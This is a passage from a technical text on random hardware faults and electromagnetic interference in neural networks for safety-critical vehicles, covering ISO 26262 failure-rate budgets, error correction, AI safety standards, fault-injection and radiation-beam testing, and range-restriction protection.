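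IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system in continuous use, SIL 3 allows between 10 and 100 FIT of dangerous failures, and SIL 4 allows between 1 and 10.

The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT applies to a whole safety goal, such as "the car must brake for pedestrians", so it covers the combined dangerous failure rate of the camera, the computer and the brake controller. Across the fleet of a million cars, this limit would allow about four dangerous failures a year. ISO 26262 presents such targets as a way to compare designs, not as a forecast of accidents.

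### Where interference fits

Electromagnetic interference has features of both random and systematic faults. Nobody can predict when a car will drive past a powerful radar, but a radar that upsets one car will probably upset others of the same design, and the remedy is to change the design. Both standards treat interference mainly as a systematic cause. They require designers to protect the system against it and to test the protection, but not to calculate a failure rate for it.

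Component failure rates come from handbooks, returned parts and radiation tests, none of which cover electromagnetic interference in traffic. A calculated rate of 8 FIT therefore excludes interference, however often it occurs.

Interference is also a problem because it can disrupt redundant channels at the same time. Suppose a car has two computers, each with 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures, and an hourly check finds any computer that has failed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², or 0.001 FIT. If 2 per cent of failures affect both computers, they fail together at a rate of 20 FIT, which is 20,000 times higher.

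IEC 61508 calls this shared percentage the beta factor and provides a checklist for estimating it, with results between 0.5 and 10 per cent. ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for shared causes but not to quantify them. A single percentage describes interference poorly because a weak field may upset neither of two identical computers in the same housing, while a strong one may upset both every time.

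### What the protections cover and miss

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64. The principle is easier to see with the four data bits 1011 and three check bits. The memory stores the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. It chooses each check bit so that a certain group of positions has an even number of ones:

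| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The stored word is 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, the groups of check bits 2 and 4 each have an odd number of ones. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the error is in position 6, and the memory flips that bit back.

If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only the group of check bit 1 is odd, so the memory would "repair" position 1 and add a third wrong bit. One more check bit, calculated over the whole word, prevents this by showing that an even number of bits changed, and the memory then reports an error it cannot repair. Three flips can still look like one, and the memory may then change a fourth bit and report a successful repair.

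Chip designers usually place neighbouring cells in different words, so that one particle seldom flips two bits in the same word. This layout does not protect against widespread damage. In Breier and colleagues' experiment, magnetic pulses flipped at least 6 per cent of the bits in a memory without error correction. If flips at that rate were spread randomly over 72-bit words, only about one word in 15 would have at most one wrong bit. An error-correcting code could not repair the other words, but it would report so many errors that the computer would detect the damage.

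Error correction also misses data that was already wrong when the memory stored it, such as a disturbed pixel or a wrong sum. If the circuit that selects the address fails, the memory may return a valid word from the wrong place. Some designs therefore include the address in the check bits.

In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. One core often runs a few cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance affects them at different points in the program. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which core is right, so the chip usually has to stop or restart.

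If both cores receive the same damaged image or read the same wrong weight, they produce the same wrong answer and the comparison does not detect it. A dip in a shared power supply can last longer than the delay between the cores, but the comparison misses the fault only if both cores make the same error. The greater limitation for learned models is the space and power needed for a second accelerator, which has thousands of multipliers, so many chips pair only their general-purpose cores.

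**Redundancy** can also mean using separate sensors, computers or models. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions (adopted unchanged in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), lists several versions. One is to run each calculation three times and take a majority vote. This catches a brief error in the arithmetic, but a wrong stored weight produces the same wrong result all three times.

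The report also suggests using different models, developed by different teams, trained on different data or run on different hardware. Such models are less likely to share a weakness, but their outputs are harder to compare. Two copies of one network should give bit-identical outputs, whereas two different networks might score the same pedestrian 0.93 and 0.85 when both work properly. The comparison therefore has to tolerate some difference, and it misses any error smaller than that tolerance.

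**Self-tests** send known patterns through a circuit and check the result. They are good at finding permanent faults, but a brief disturbance in the logic has usually passed before the next test. The interval between tests also matters. In the earlier example, the car could fail to detect a pedestrian who came into view at 40 metres for about 1.5 seconds and still avoid a collision. A test every tenth of a second would leave time to react, while a test that runs only when the car starts could leave a fault undetected for the whole drive.

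### A worked budget

Suppose the memory that holds a network's weights and activations has 1,000 FIT, and error correction covers 99 per cent of its faults. That leaves 10 FIT, the whole ASIL D allowance. But a learned model masks many errors. If λ is the memory's failure rate and m is the share of the remaining faults that the model masks, the rate of dangerous failures is

λ × (1 − DC) × (1 − m)

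| Coverage | Share masked by the model | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | no credit taken | 10 FIT |
| 99% | 90% | 1 FIT |
| 99% | 80% | 2 FIT |
| 98% | 90% | 2 FIT |

If the manufacturer retrains the model and the share of faults it masks drops from 90 to 80 per cent, the rate of dangerous failures doubles, even though the hardware is the same. In this example, losing 1 percentage point of diagnostic coverage would have the same effect.

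Two FIT is well below the limit of 10, but that limit also covers failures in other parts. Suppose the camera has 3 FIT of dangerous failures, the accelerator 4, the brake controller 1.5 and the memory 1, for a total of 9.5. After retraining, the memory has 2 FIT and the total is 10.5, just over the limit. If the accelerator's 4 FIT also relied on 90 per cent masking, that figure would double to 8 and the total would be 14.5. An engineer who saw the new weights as only a data update might not repeat the calculation. Scholz and colleagues write that a model update must trigger a review of the safety assumptions.

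An error counts as masked only if it has no effect on the output at any time while it lasts. A wrong weight that affects one frame in 1,000 may look harmless in a short test, but a camera running at 30 frames per second captures 1,000 frames in 33 seconds. Measuring the share of errors that are masked requires fault injection or radiation tests.

### The case for counting every fault as dangerous

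A carmaker can avoid these difficulties by assuming that the network masks no faults. It counts every fault that the hardware does not detect or correct as dangerous, and adds protection until the total is below the limit. If the count is complete, the true rate of dangerous failures cannot exceed the calculated rate, whichever network the car runs. Even if the model masked none of the remaining errors, the memory would contribute no more than 10 FIT.

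This is a strong argument for relying on ordinary hardware assessment. Hardware engineers don't need to know what any weight does, and a retrained model of the same size needs no new calculation. The method also avoids the risk of overestimating the masked share from too few tests. TR 5469 gives this approach some support. It treats hardware that runs AI as subject to random failures, like any other hardware, and refers to the fault models in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. It also states that a system's required level of safety does not depend on whether it uses AI.

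The approach suits a small model on a well-protected chip. Scholz and colleagues describe a network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the position of an electric motor's rotor from the motor's currents and voltages. The network runs on a microcontroller that complies with ASIL D. If the chip's own mechanisms cover enough faults in every circuit the network uses, the safety calculation can leave out the network's sensitivity to errors.

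The argument requires that the coverage figure not depend on the model. Error-correcting memory and paired processors satisfy this because they treat weights and activations as plain bits. But the coverage of a check that rejects implausible outputs does depend on the model, because a different network may make errors that look more plausible.

### What this approach costs and leaves out

The main cost of counting every fault as dangerous is extra hardware. If an accelerator's arithmetic and control circuits have a fault rate of 500 FIT and no protection, this method puts them at 50 times the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. To meet the limit, the maker needs 98 per cent coverage, and running every calculation on two accelerators would be an expensive way to get it.

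Masking may offer a cheaper way to meet the limit. Li and colleagues report that up to 1.6 per cent of faults change the output. At that rate, the unprotected accelerator would have 8 FIT of dangerous failures. Brown's upper figure of 9 per cent would give 45 FIT, although it includes hangs, which a timer can detect. The rate depends heavily on the model and chip. If a maker uses masking to meet the limit, the safety calculation has to include the model's response to faults.

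Counting every fault as dangerous also hides differences between models, so it gives the maker no reason to choose a safer number format. For example, a 32-bit and an 8-bit network in the same memory get the same 10 FIT if the maker counts the whole memory, even though the 8-bit one may tolerate far more flipped bits.

Detected faults can also make a system unavailable. If each of a million cars had a detected fault rate of 990 FIT and had to restart its computer after each fault, there would be about 400 restarts a year across the fleet. That is tolerable if emergency braking is unavailable for only a few seconds each time. A drone may not be able to stay in the air that long without its controller.

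Sensors are a more serious gap. A thorough calculation includes the camera's own failure rate, but it is hard to say what share of wrong but plausible pictures any mechanism would detect. The maker could also count all camera faults as dangerous, but would then need a second sensor to get below the limit.

Fault counts cannot cover electromagnetic interference because there is no rate for it. A maker who counts every random fault as dangerous still has to deal with interference through design, immunity tests and techniques such as those in IEEE 1848.

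### What the AI safety documents require

Several newer documents deal specifically with AI, but not all of them set requirements. A standard or specification can contain requirements, normally marked by "shall", that a company must meet to claim conformity, whereas a technical report contains only information and advice. None of these documents is law in itself, although a regulation or contract can make one binding.

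ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise in cars without a malfunction, such as when a working camera cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun. According to Scholz and colleagues, the standard addresses performance limits and the conditions that expose them. A flipped bit in a weight is a malfunction, so it falls under ISO 26262.

Interference can fall on either side of this boundary. When other cars' radars raise the noise in a healthy radar receiver, the sensor is working as designed in a difficult environment, which fits ISO 21448. A cracked shield that lets a motor disturb the camera cable is a hardware fault, so it fits ISO 26262. If the same purple strips appear on an intact cable in an unusually strong field, an engineer could argue for either standard, and two teams might each assume the other is dealing with it.

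ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific document for road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full standard. According to ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2024), its scope includes random hardware errors in AI elements, but for these errors it mostly refers back to the existing standard, ISO 26262. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the requirement that makers "shall" fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults pose no unreasonable risk.

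The document's introduction describes its safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies", meaning weaknesses of a correctly running model rather than hardware faults (ISO). The August 2024 draft has an annex on gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which covers the standard's system and software parts but not its hardware part (ISO). This suggests that the drafters expected the hardware rules to apply to learned models more or less unchanged. No clause or annex heading in the published version mentions electromagnetic interference.

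One requirement could indirectly cover hardware faults. Makers must identify differences between the computer on which they develop a model and the one on which it will run, most obviously in number formats and speed, and evaluate how these could affect safety. They could also consider that the car's computer has less memory protection, but the requirement, as Hawkins gives it, does not oblige them to inject faults into the model.

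Hawkins's worked example derives requirements for a network that detects stop signs, including one to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. It assumes that others deal with hardware failures. This division of work is reasonable if the hardware team counts every uncovered fault as dangerous. If the hardware team takes credit for masking instead, someone has to find out how often a fault makes the network miss a sign in many frames in a row, and the example does not assign this task to anyone.

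ISO has begun to replace the specification with a full standard in several parts. On 7 October 2026, it registered the parts on general requirements (ISO's *Road Vehicles*) and definitions (ISO) as new projects. The planned scope refers only to "AI errors" and no longer names random hardware errors. The new standard may still cover them, since Hawkins also uses "AI errors" for errors with hardware causes.

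**ISO/IEC TR 5469**, published in 2024, applies to all industries and contains only advice. Its section on random hardware failures states that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors. It nevertheless suggests evaluating what share of failures leads to safe behaviour, for instance by injecting faults into individual weights. The section on AI hardware notes that hardware faults can disturb sensor signals, but neither section mentions electromagnetic interference.

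"Low" is a fair summary of the average effect of random bit flips in many image classifiers, but it is too reassuring as general advice because Hong and colleagues found many vulnerable parameters in 32-bit networks. A reader who stopped there might skip the fault injection that the Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends next.

The report's successor, **ISO/IEC TS 22440**, will be a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards for functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and makers are to use it together with those standards (*Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN). Part 2 will give guidance (BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*), and Part 3 will give examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when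 its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*).

**ED-324/ARP6983** is aviation's counterpart, a joint project of the European standards body EUROCAE and the American SAE International. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, states that the sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links that support a model "are treated as random hardware". This appears to mean the usual analysis of hardware failures applies to them. The deployed model counts as software, which is either correct or incorrect. The slides do not mention faults that change a correct model during a flight. They also do not mention electromagnetic interference, for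 which aviation has separate rules.

The document's first issue will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C, which is for functions whose failure would be "major" but not hazardous or catastrophic. A learned model that moved an airliner's control surfaces, as the A320's ELACs do, would need a higher level and would not be covered.

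## Testing a model by fault injection and radiation beams

A carmaker that relies on masking in its safety calculation has to measure how many faults the model masks. Faults are too rare in normal use to wait for, so testers cause them on purpose. They can change bits in software or in a simulation of the chip, disturb the real chip with a magnetic pulse, or put it in a particle beam.

### One campaign, step by step

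*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple software fault-injection campaign on two 32-bit floating-point networks, a digit classifier based on LeNet and the object detector Tiny YOLO.

1. **Record a fault-free run.** The undamaged network processes a fixed set of pictures, and the tester stores its outputs. The team used 37 digits for LeNet and seven photographs for YOLO.
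2. **Choose a fault model.** The team chose permanent faults that hold one bit of one weight at 0 or at 1. LeNet has about 210 million such faults.
3. **Inject.** A program picks a fault at random, changes the bit and runs all the pictures again.
4. **Compare.** The program compares the new outputs with the stored ones, picture by picture.
5. **Classify.** For LeNet, a fault is masked if nothing changed, safe if the top score moved by less than 5 per cent, and unsafe if it moved further or the top class changed. For YOLO, a missing object, a wrong label or a clearly shifted box is unsafe.
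6. **Estimate.** The program removes the fault and goes on to the next. At the end, the share of unsafe faults in the sample is the estimate for all possible faults.

LeNet takes 47 milliseconds per picture, so testing all 210 million faults on 37 pictures would take more than 11 years. Testing the team's sample of about 37,700 faults takes roughly 18 hours.

Step 4 compares against the fault-free output because comparing with the correct answers can hide a fault's effect. *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment* (Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues, 2021) reports that memory damage changed a digit classifier's answers but raised its accuracy from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent, because the damaged network happened to get two difficult digits right.

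The limits in step 5 have to suit the number of pictures. Kučerák and colleagues counted a trial as unchanged if accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of normal. With only 64 pictures, one wrong answer shifts accuracy by 1.6 points, so they based their main comparisons on 512 pictures.

### How many injections are enough

Testers commonly calculate the sample size with this formula:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

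N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, and p the expected share of harmful faults. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 per cent. Nobody knows p in advance, so testers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

The classifier ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, or 374 million bits in 32-bit format. With a margin of 1 percentage point (e = 0.01) and t²p(1 − p) = 0.96, the formula gives n ≈ 9,600. A network ten times as large needs practically the same sample size, just as an opinion poll needs no more people in a large country than in a small one.

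Because the margin is in percentage points, it is too coarse for rare events. If 0.1 per cent of flips do harm, a margin of 1 point is ten times the rate being estimated. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 points at that rate takes about 384,000 injections.

It also accounts only for the choice of faults and leaves out the choice of pictures. In Ruospo's campaign, a photograph of several horses produced far more unsafe faults than the other six photographs, and a damaged network identified the horses as a single sheep. Another 10,000 injections with the same seven photographs would not show how faults affect the network's output on other difficult scenes.

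### What an average hides

Suppose that flipping the top exponent bit ruins the network for 40 per cent of the weights, and that flipping any of the other 31 bits does nothing. The average share of harmful flips across all bits is then 40/32, or 1.25 per cent. A random sample of 9,600 flips would include about 300 flips of the top bit, of which about 120 would be harmful. That is enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 percentage points. But a network in which every bit is slightly risky could have the same average. The difference matters to a designer because guarding one bit per weight would remove all the harm in the first network.

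Random sampling also gives little information about small layers. ResNet-18's first layer has 9,408 weights, 0.08 per cent of the total, so about eight of the 9,600 flips fall in it. In nearly four out of five campaigns, none of those flips hits a top exponent bit. Yet the first layers were among the most sensitive in several of the experiments on stored weights.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the tester samples each layer and bit position separately, then weights each result by its share of all the bits. If 3,200 of the 9,600 injections go to the top exponent bit, the margin of error on its 40 per cent figure falls from 5.5 points to 1.7. A thorough test needs many more injections. With about 20 layers and 32 bit positions, running 9,600 injections for each combination takes about six million.

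Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce the number by also sorting faults by the value they corrupt. Flipping the top exponent bit makes an activation of 0.5 enormous, but it turns an activation of 3 into almost 0. Their program records the values in each layer during a fault-free run. For each bit, it then divides the range of values into intervals, usually no more than 15, within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. Each interval receives injections in proportion to

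W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of values in the interval and r is a risk score between 0 and 1. If r is close to 0 or 1, the outcome is nearly certain and a few injections are enough. The final estimate weights each interval's measured failure rate by W.

The team tested TreeFI on ResNet8, a network small enough for them to inject all 9.4 million activation faults on their list. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an established statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Both stayed within the target margin of 1 point. In larger networks, TreeFI used up to 72 times fewer injections for activations, but only 6 to 18 times fewer for weights, whose values vary less.

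The risk score depends only on how much the number changes, not on how the network uses it. A badly chosen score can therefore leave an important interval with too few injections. The team tried 88 settings on ResNet8, and 28 missed the target margin. Most of those 28 concentrated the injections too sharply. The experiments used only 32-bit floating point, so the saving for an 8-bit camera network is unknown.

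### When no injection does harm

If none of n independent trials produces a dangerous outcome, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such outcomes is below 3/n. At a rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent. After 9,600 harmless injections, for example, the limit is about 1 in 3,200. This is the same calculation as for the 3,000 driving situations in an immunity test.

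The limit applies only to the kinds of faults and scenes in the sample. For example, the 5,000 harmless random injections in the DriveFI study put the rate of harmful faults below 0.06 per cent for the kinds of faults injected. That limit does not cover the extreme output values used in the same team's search.

Trials also have to be independent. A tester who damages one weight and runs 1,000 pictures through the model has run one trial of the damage, not 1,000.

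Fault injection gives a rate per fault, which an engineer multiplies by how often such faults occur to get a rate per hour. If the memory has 10 FIT of uncorrected faults and 3,000 injections do no harm, the dangerous rate is below 10 × 3/3,000 = 0.01 FIT, provided that the injected faults resemble the real ones.

### Software, registers, chip or beam

| Method | Realism | Cost | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
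| Software injection | Reaches only the numbers the program handles | Low; runs on any computer | Every weight and activation |
| Register-level simulation | Includes registers, timing and control signals of the simulated circuits | Slow, and needs the chip's design | Every register at every clock cycle |
| Magnetic pulse on a chip | Real chip and software, but an artificial disturbance | Bench equipment; thousands of pulses are practical | Mostly the outputs |
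| Particle beam | Real chip and real particles, at a greatly increased rate | Booked hours at a special facility | Mostly the outputs; the tester cannot choose where a particle hits |

Jonckers and colleagues simulated their accelerator because a tester can observe few signals inside a physical chip, although a beam test is closer to real conditions.

The main obstacle to register-level simulation is speed. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first layer of ResNet-50 took 29 minutes when simulating a complete chip with a 16-by-16 grid of multipliers, but under four seconds with their tool, which simulates only the grid. For fault injection, the tool runs the network as ordinary software and uses the grid simulation only for the small block of multiplications that contains the fault. On average, the grid simulation was 569 times faster than simulating the complete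 chip, and a fault campaign took 6 per cent longer than injection in software alone.

The tool can also flip control bits that do not exist in software. One of these bits makes a cell in the grid take over the running sum from the cell above. An error in that bit for a single clock cycle corrupts the results of that cell and every cell below it. Tonetto and colleagues checked that their tool gives the same wrong numbers as an established simulator. This confirms that the shortcut works, but not that either simulation matches a manufactured chip. The tool leaves out the rest of the chip, including the circuits that move data to and from the grid.

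A magnetic pulse tests everything on the chip, including circuits whose design is secret. The tester can choose where the pulse hits, but in Kučerák's set-up its timing was uncertain by milliseconds, so the team could not tell which layer of the model was running when it arrived. The share of harmful pulses also can't be used as a failure rate on the road. Kučerák and colleagues write that pulse tests do not replace neutron beam tests where those are feasible.

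### From beam hours to FIT

A beam test can give a rate because testers know how many neutrons hit the chip and how many hit it in ordinary use. The calculation goes through the cross-section σ, the number of events divided by the number of neutrons per square centimetre during the test:

FIT = σ × natural flux × 10⁹

The natural flux of energetic neutrons in New York is about 13 per square centimetre per hour. ChipIR, a beamline near Oxford, delivers 5 million per square centimetre per second, so one hour in the beam corresponds to about 1.4 billion hours on the ground, or 160,000 years.

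*Characterization of Single-Event Effects in a Microcontroller with an Artificial Neural Network* (2024) reports such a test of a low-power chip with a built-in network accelerator. The cross-section for crashes, hangs and resets was 1.72 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres, which gives 2.24 FIT at sea level. At an airliner's altitude of 12 kilometres, the flux is about 300 times higher, so the same chip would have about 670 FIT.

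The number of errors observed limits the precision of a beam test. A chip with 10 FIT of silent errors would produce about 14 an hour at ChipIR. A chip with 1 FIT would take about ten hours to produce that many, and its true rate could still be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 1.7 FIT. In *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), the uncertainty was still large after more than 15 hours of effective beam time with one graphics processor. Testing several chips at once reduces the uncertainty.

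The beam's high neutron rate also distorts the test, because errors accumulate in stored data. In the microcontroller study, some runs had hundreds of wrong weights at once, which would hardly ever happen in a car. Testers can limit this accumulation by reloading the network often. A neutron beam also does not reproduce voltage dips, ageing or radio interference.

### How well injection predicts beam results

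*Demystifying GPU Reliability* found that the silent-error rates predicted from fault injection on graphics processors were mostly within a factor of five of the rates measured in a beam. This accuracy is enough to tell a serious problem from a negligible one, but with a predicted rate of 4 FIT, the actual rate could be 20 FIT, twice the ASIL D limit.

The fault model explains part of the gap. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, the object detector YOLOv3 had 8.66 times as many misdetections in the beam as single-bit injection had predicted. The researchers then injected more complex errors found in earlier register-level simulations. For example, a fault in a shared circuit can corrupt the results of all 32 calculations that the processor runs together. With these errors, the predicted rate came very close to the measured one.

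Software injection can also overestimate the effect of faults. Tonetto and colleagues compared it with register-level injection on ten 8-bit networks. On average, a fault changed the top class 2.98 per cent of the time in software and 0.55 per cent at register level. The register-level rate was lower because many faults disappear inside the grid and never reach the numbers that software handles.

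| Network | Software injection (%) | Register-level injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95 | 0.91 |

The ratio ranges from 1.6 for GoogLeNet to 11 for DeiT-T, so a tester cannot correct the software results with a single factor. The models' ranking also changes. DeiT-T looks nearly four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software, but it is slightly less vulnerable at register level.

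Software injection thus underestimated the effect of faults on YOLOv3 and overestimated it for these networks. It leaves out both the masking of faults inside a chip and the faults that spread across many results, and the relative size of these two effects depends on the hardware.

The microcontroller study also compared beam tests with fault injection in software. In the beam, the runs that ended in a wrong class had at most 490 wrong weights for one network and 110 for another. The researchers then flipped random weight bits in software until a picture's class changed. This took an average of 1,316 flips for the first network and 2,628 for the second, and never fewer than 570 and 824. The damaged weights alone therefore probably did not cause the errors in the beam. Some wrong outputs also stayed the same from picture to picture until the processor reset, which suggests a fault in the accelerator's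 control circuits or in a stored memory address. A fault injection campaign limited to weights would have missed the failures that produced wrong answers.

### Faults that affect many bits at once

Many campaigns flip one random bit at a time, which is convenient because a tester can list every bit and draw a fair sample. Bires and colleagues say they use single flips to test their sampling method, not because real faults always affect only one bit.

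Matana Luza and colleagues tested one type of memory chip in a neutron beam. In about 45 hours of beam time, they found single flipped bits (0.39 FIT per megabit), bits stuck at one value (0.20 FIT per megabit) and block errors (0.58 FIT for the whole chip). A block error corrupted up to 2,048 addresses, probably because a shared readout circuit failed briefly. Across the whole 64-megabit chip, the rates are about 25 FIT for flipped bits and 13 FIT for stuck bits, so block errors are only 1.5 per cent of events.

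The team then replayed the recorded faults in software, in three versions of a digit classifier. With single flips at the rate seen in the beam, only one of 50 runs of the 32-bit floating-point version lost any accuracy, and the integer versions lost none. A test using only single flips would have made the classifier look almost immune, but block errors were far worse. Of the 37 recorded, 17 hit the floating-point version's parameters, and seven of those made every later answer wrong. The same happened with four of the 11 that hit the 16-bit integer version's parameters and one of the 15 that hit the 8-bit version's.

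When the team put a memory chip holding the real networks in the beam, they saw the same kinds of failure as in the replay, such as outputs that were all NaN or the same answer for every picture. This supports the method of measuring a chip's faults once and replaying them in different models, but the evidence is limited because there were only ten faulty runs and more than 40 per cent of all runs stopped early.

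Faults from electromagnetic pulses resemble the single-flip model even less. In the memory-chip experiment by Breier and colleagues, each pulse changed about two million bits, at much the same addresses each time. Many of these bits did not simply flip. In a sample the team printed, whole rows of 16 bytes held the same value after the pulse, whatever they had held before. Flipping 6 per cent of the bits at random would change about as many bits, but not in the same pattern.

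A tester can also replay such a pattern. A pattern from one coil position is only one sample, however many bits it changes. Ruospo and colleagues point out that there are practically endless combinations of multiple faults and no statistically sound way to choose among them. The formula for n does not help because it requires a list of possible faults to draw from.

The type of fault can also change which part of a network appears most vulnerable. In Ruospo's study, permanent faults did more harm in LeNet's convolutional layers than in its later layers, whereas earlier studies of transient faults had found the opposite.

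### A test plan for the braking camera

Suppose the camera's network uses 8-bit weights and its memory has error correction. The carmaker first has to define a dangerous outcome. For a pedestrian who comes into view at 40 metres, the limit in the earlier example was 44 missed frames in a row, so the test material should be video sequences, not single pictures. It should include pedestrians at dusk whose detection scores are just above the threshold, and empty roads on which the car must not brake. Testers run every sequence twice without faults. If the two runs differ, they need to set a tolerance before they can attribute any change to a fault.

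To test the sensor, engineers record raw frames while the camera and its real cable are in the immunity test chamber. They note which rows disappear or change and for how long, then apply the same damage to the test sequences. For each kind of damage, they report the longest interruption in detecting a pedestrian and the number of false alarms. These results don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such interference occurs in traffic.

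Testers inject only memory faults that error correction would not fix, such as two flips in the same word, a word from the wrong address, or a block error. They need the memory maker's beam data to know how common each kind is. They sample the first layer, the other 8-bit weights, the 32-bit biases and the scales separately, since a simple random sample would include few values from the small groups. Each fault stays in place for the whole sequence, just as it would remain in a car's memory until the next reload.

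The required number of injections depends on the claim being tested. The earlier safety budget assumed that the model masks 90 per cent of uncorrected memory faults. If 50 of 1,000 injections are dangerous, the rate is 5 per cent with a margin of about 1.4 points, and the claim holds. If 95 are dangerous, the rate could be above 11 per cent, and the carmaker has to test more, claim a lower masking rate or add protection. This margin applies to a random sample. For a stratified sample, testers have to combine the margins of the groups.

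The carmaker will probably have to ask the chip supplier to run register-level fault injection on the accelerator, because few suppliers hand over their designs. The supplier should include accumulators and control signals and pass on the error patterns, which the carmaker can replay on its own sequences. Testers also apply magnetic pulses to complete boards, during inference and while the network is loaded but idle. They should use several boards and run an equally long series without pulses for comparison. After each pulse, they check the stored weights, where the chip allows it, and continue the sequence to see whether any error lasts.

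A beam test then measures how often the same boards crash or give wrong results. If the carmaker expects 5 FIT of silent errors, 20 hours at ChipIR would produce about 140 of them, enough for a margin of error of roughly 17 per cent. Testers then use a driving simulator to check whether the rest of the car can compensate for faults that interrupt detection for more than a few frames.

### Which changes require a repeat

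Ruospo and colleagues warn that each network needs its own analysis and that even a small change, such as updated weights, could alter the result. Repeating every measurement after each update would be impractical, but some remain valid.

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, same structure and format | Sensor and memory injection; replay of accelerator error patterns | Raw fault rates and error patterns of the chips |
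| Quantising to another number format | The same, plus register-level injection and pulse tests | Raw fault rate per bit of memory |
| Recompiling with identical weights | Fault-free run; block errors; register-level and pulse tests | Single-weight injection, if the outputs are unchanged |
| New accelerator or memory chip | Beam and pulse tests, register-level injection, memory fault patterns | Sensor injection, if the outputs are unchanged |

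The microcontroller study supports keeping the raw rates. Its two networks had very different numbers of wrong weights under the beam but about the same rate per weight, because that rate depends on the memory itself, not its contents.

Recompiling is easy to overlook because the weights stay the same, but it can move them to other addresses, so that a block error at a fixed address hits different layers or misses the network. It can also change how the chip schedules its work. When Kučerák and colleagues ran the same network on the same Neural Compute Stick chip but let it process several requests at once instead of one after another, the share of pulses that made the stick hang or fail rose from about 25 to 48 per cent.

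After retraining, testers can save effort by injecting the same list of faults into the old and new networks. If 300 of 9,600 faults were harmful before and 330 are harmful now, the difference of 30 could easily be chance if the counts came from two separate random samples. Testers who use the same list can also see how many faults changed, for example that 60 became harmful and 30 became harmless. A split that uneven would occur only about once in 500 times if retraining had made no real difference.

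## Protecting a learned model against faults

If tests on the braking camera show that too many faults stop it from detecting pedestrians, the carmaker has to add protection. Suppose a bit flip could turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. The carmaker can deal with this fault in four ways.

| Aim | What happens to the weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The bit does not flip | Shielding, filters, a less sensitive memory chip |
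| Detect | The bit flips and a check raises an alarm | Checksums, supervising networks, watchdogs |
| Correct | The computer restores 0.5 | Error-correcting memory, reloading, majority votes |
| Tolerate | The weight stays wrong but the output remains usable | Range restriction, bounded activation functions, training with injected faults |

Detection helps only if something acts on the alarm, and correction requires an intact copy of the data or extra check bits. Tolerance requires neither, but the fault can remain in the system unnoticed.

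### Range restriction

The most harmful flips usually produce values far larger than any the network normally calculates. Range restriction records the normal range and cuts off everything outside it. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, automated this in a tool called Ranger:

1. **Record.** The network processes about a fifth of its training data, and the tester notes the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
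2. **Limit.** Ranger adds an operation after each activation function that replaces any value above the recorded maximum with the maximum, and any value below the minimum with the minimum.
3. **Extend.** It applies the same limits after pooling and similar steps, because a fault can also occur there.

The third step matters because limits differ between layers. In one of the paper's examples, a fault during pooling changes a 2 to 1,026. The next activation function has a limit of 1,000, which would barely reduce the error. The pooling step only passes on values from a layer with a limit of 10, so applying that limit straight after pooling leaves an error of at most 8.

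In the earlier toy network, a pooled value of 1.6 gave "pedestrian" a score of 2.9 and "lamp post" a score of 2.1. Suppose the largest value recorded at that point in the network was 3.0. The table also includes a less clear picture, with normal scores of 2.9 and 2.7.

| Picture | Faulty value | After the limit | Pedestrian | Lamp post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 2.80 | correct class |
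| Unclear | 60 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 3.40 | wrong class |
| Unclear | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.99 | 3.15 | wrong class, limit never reached |

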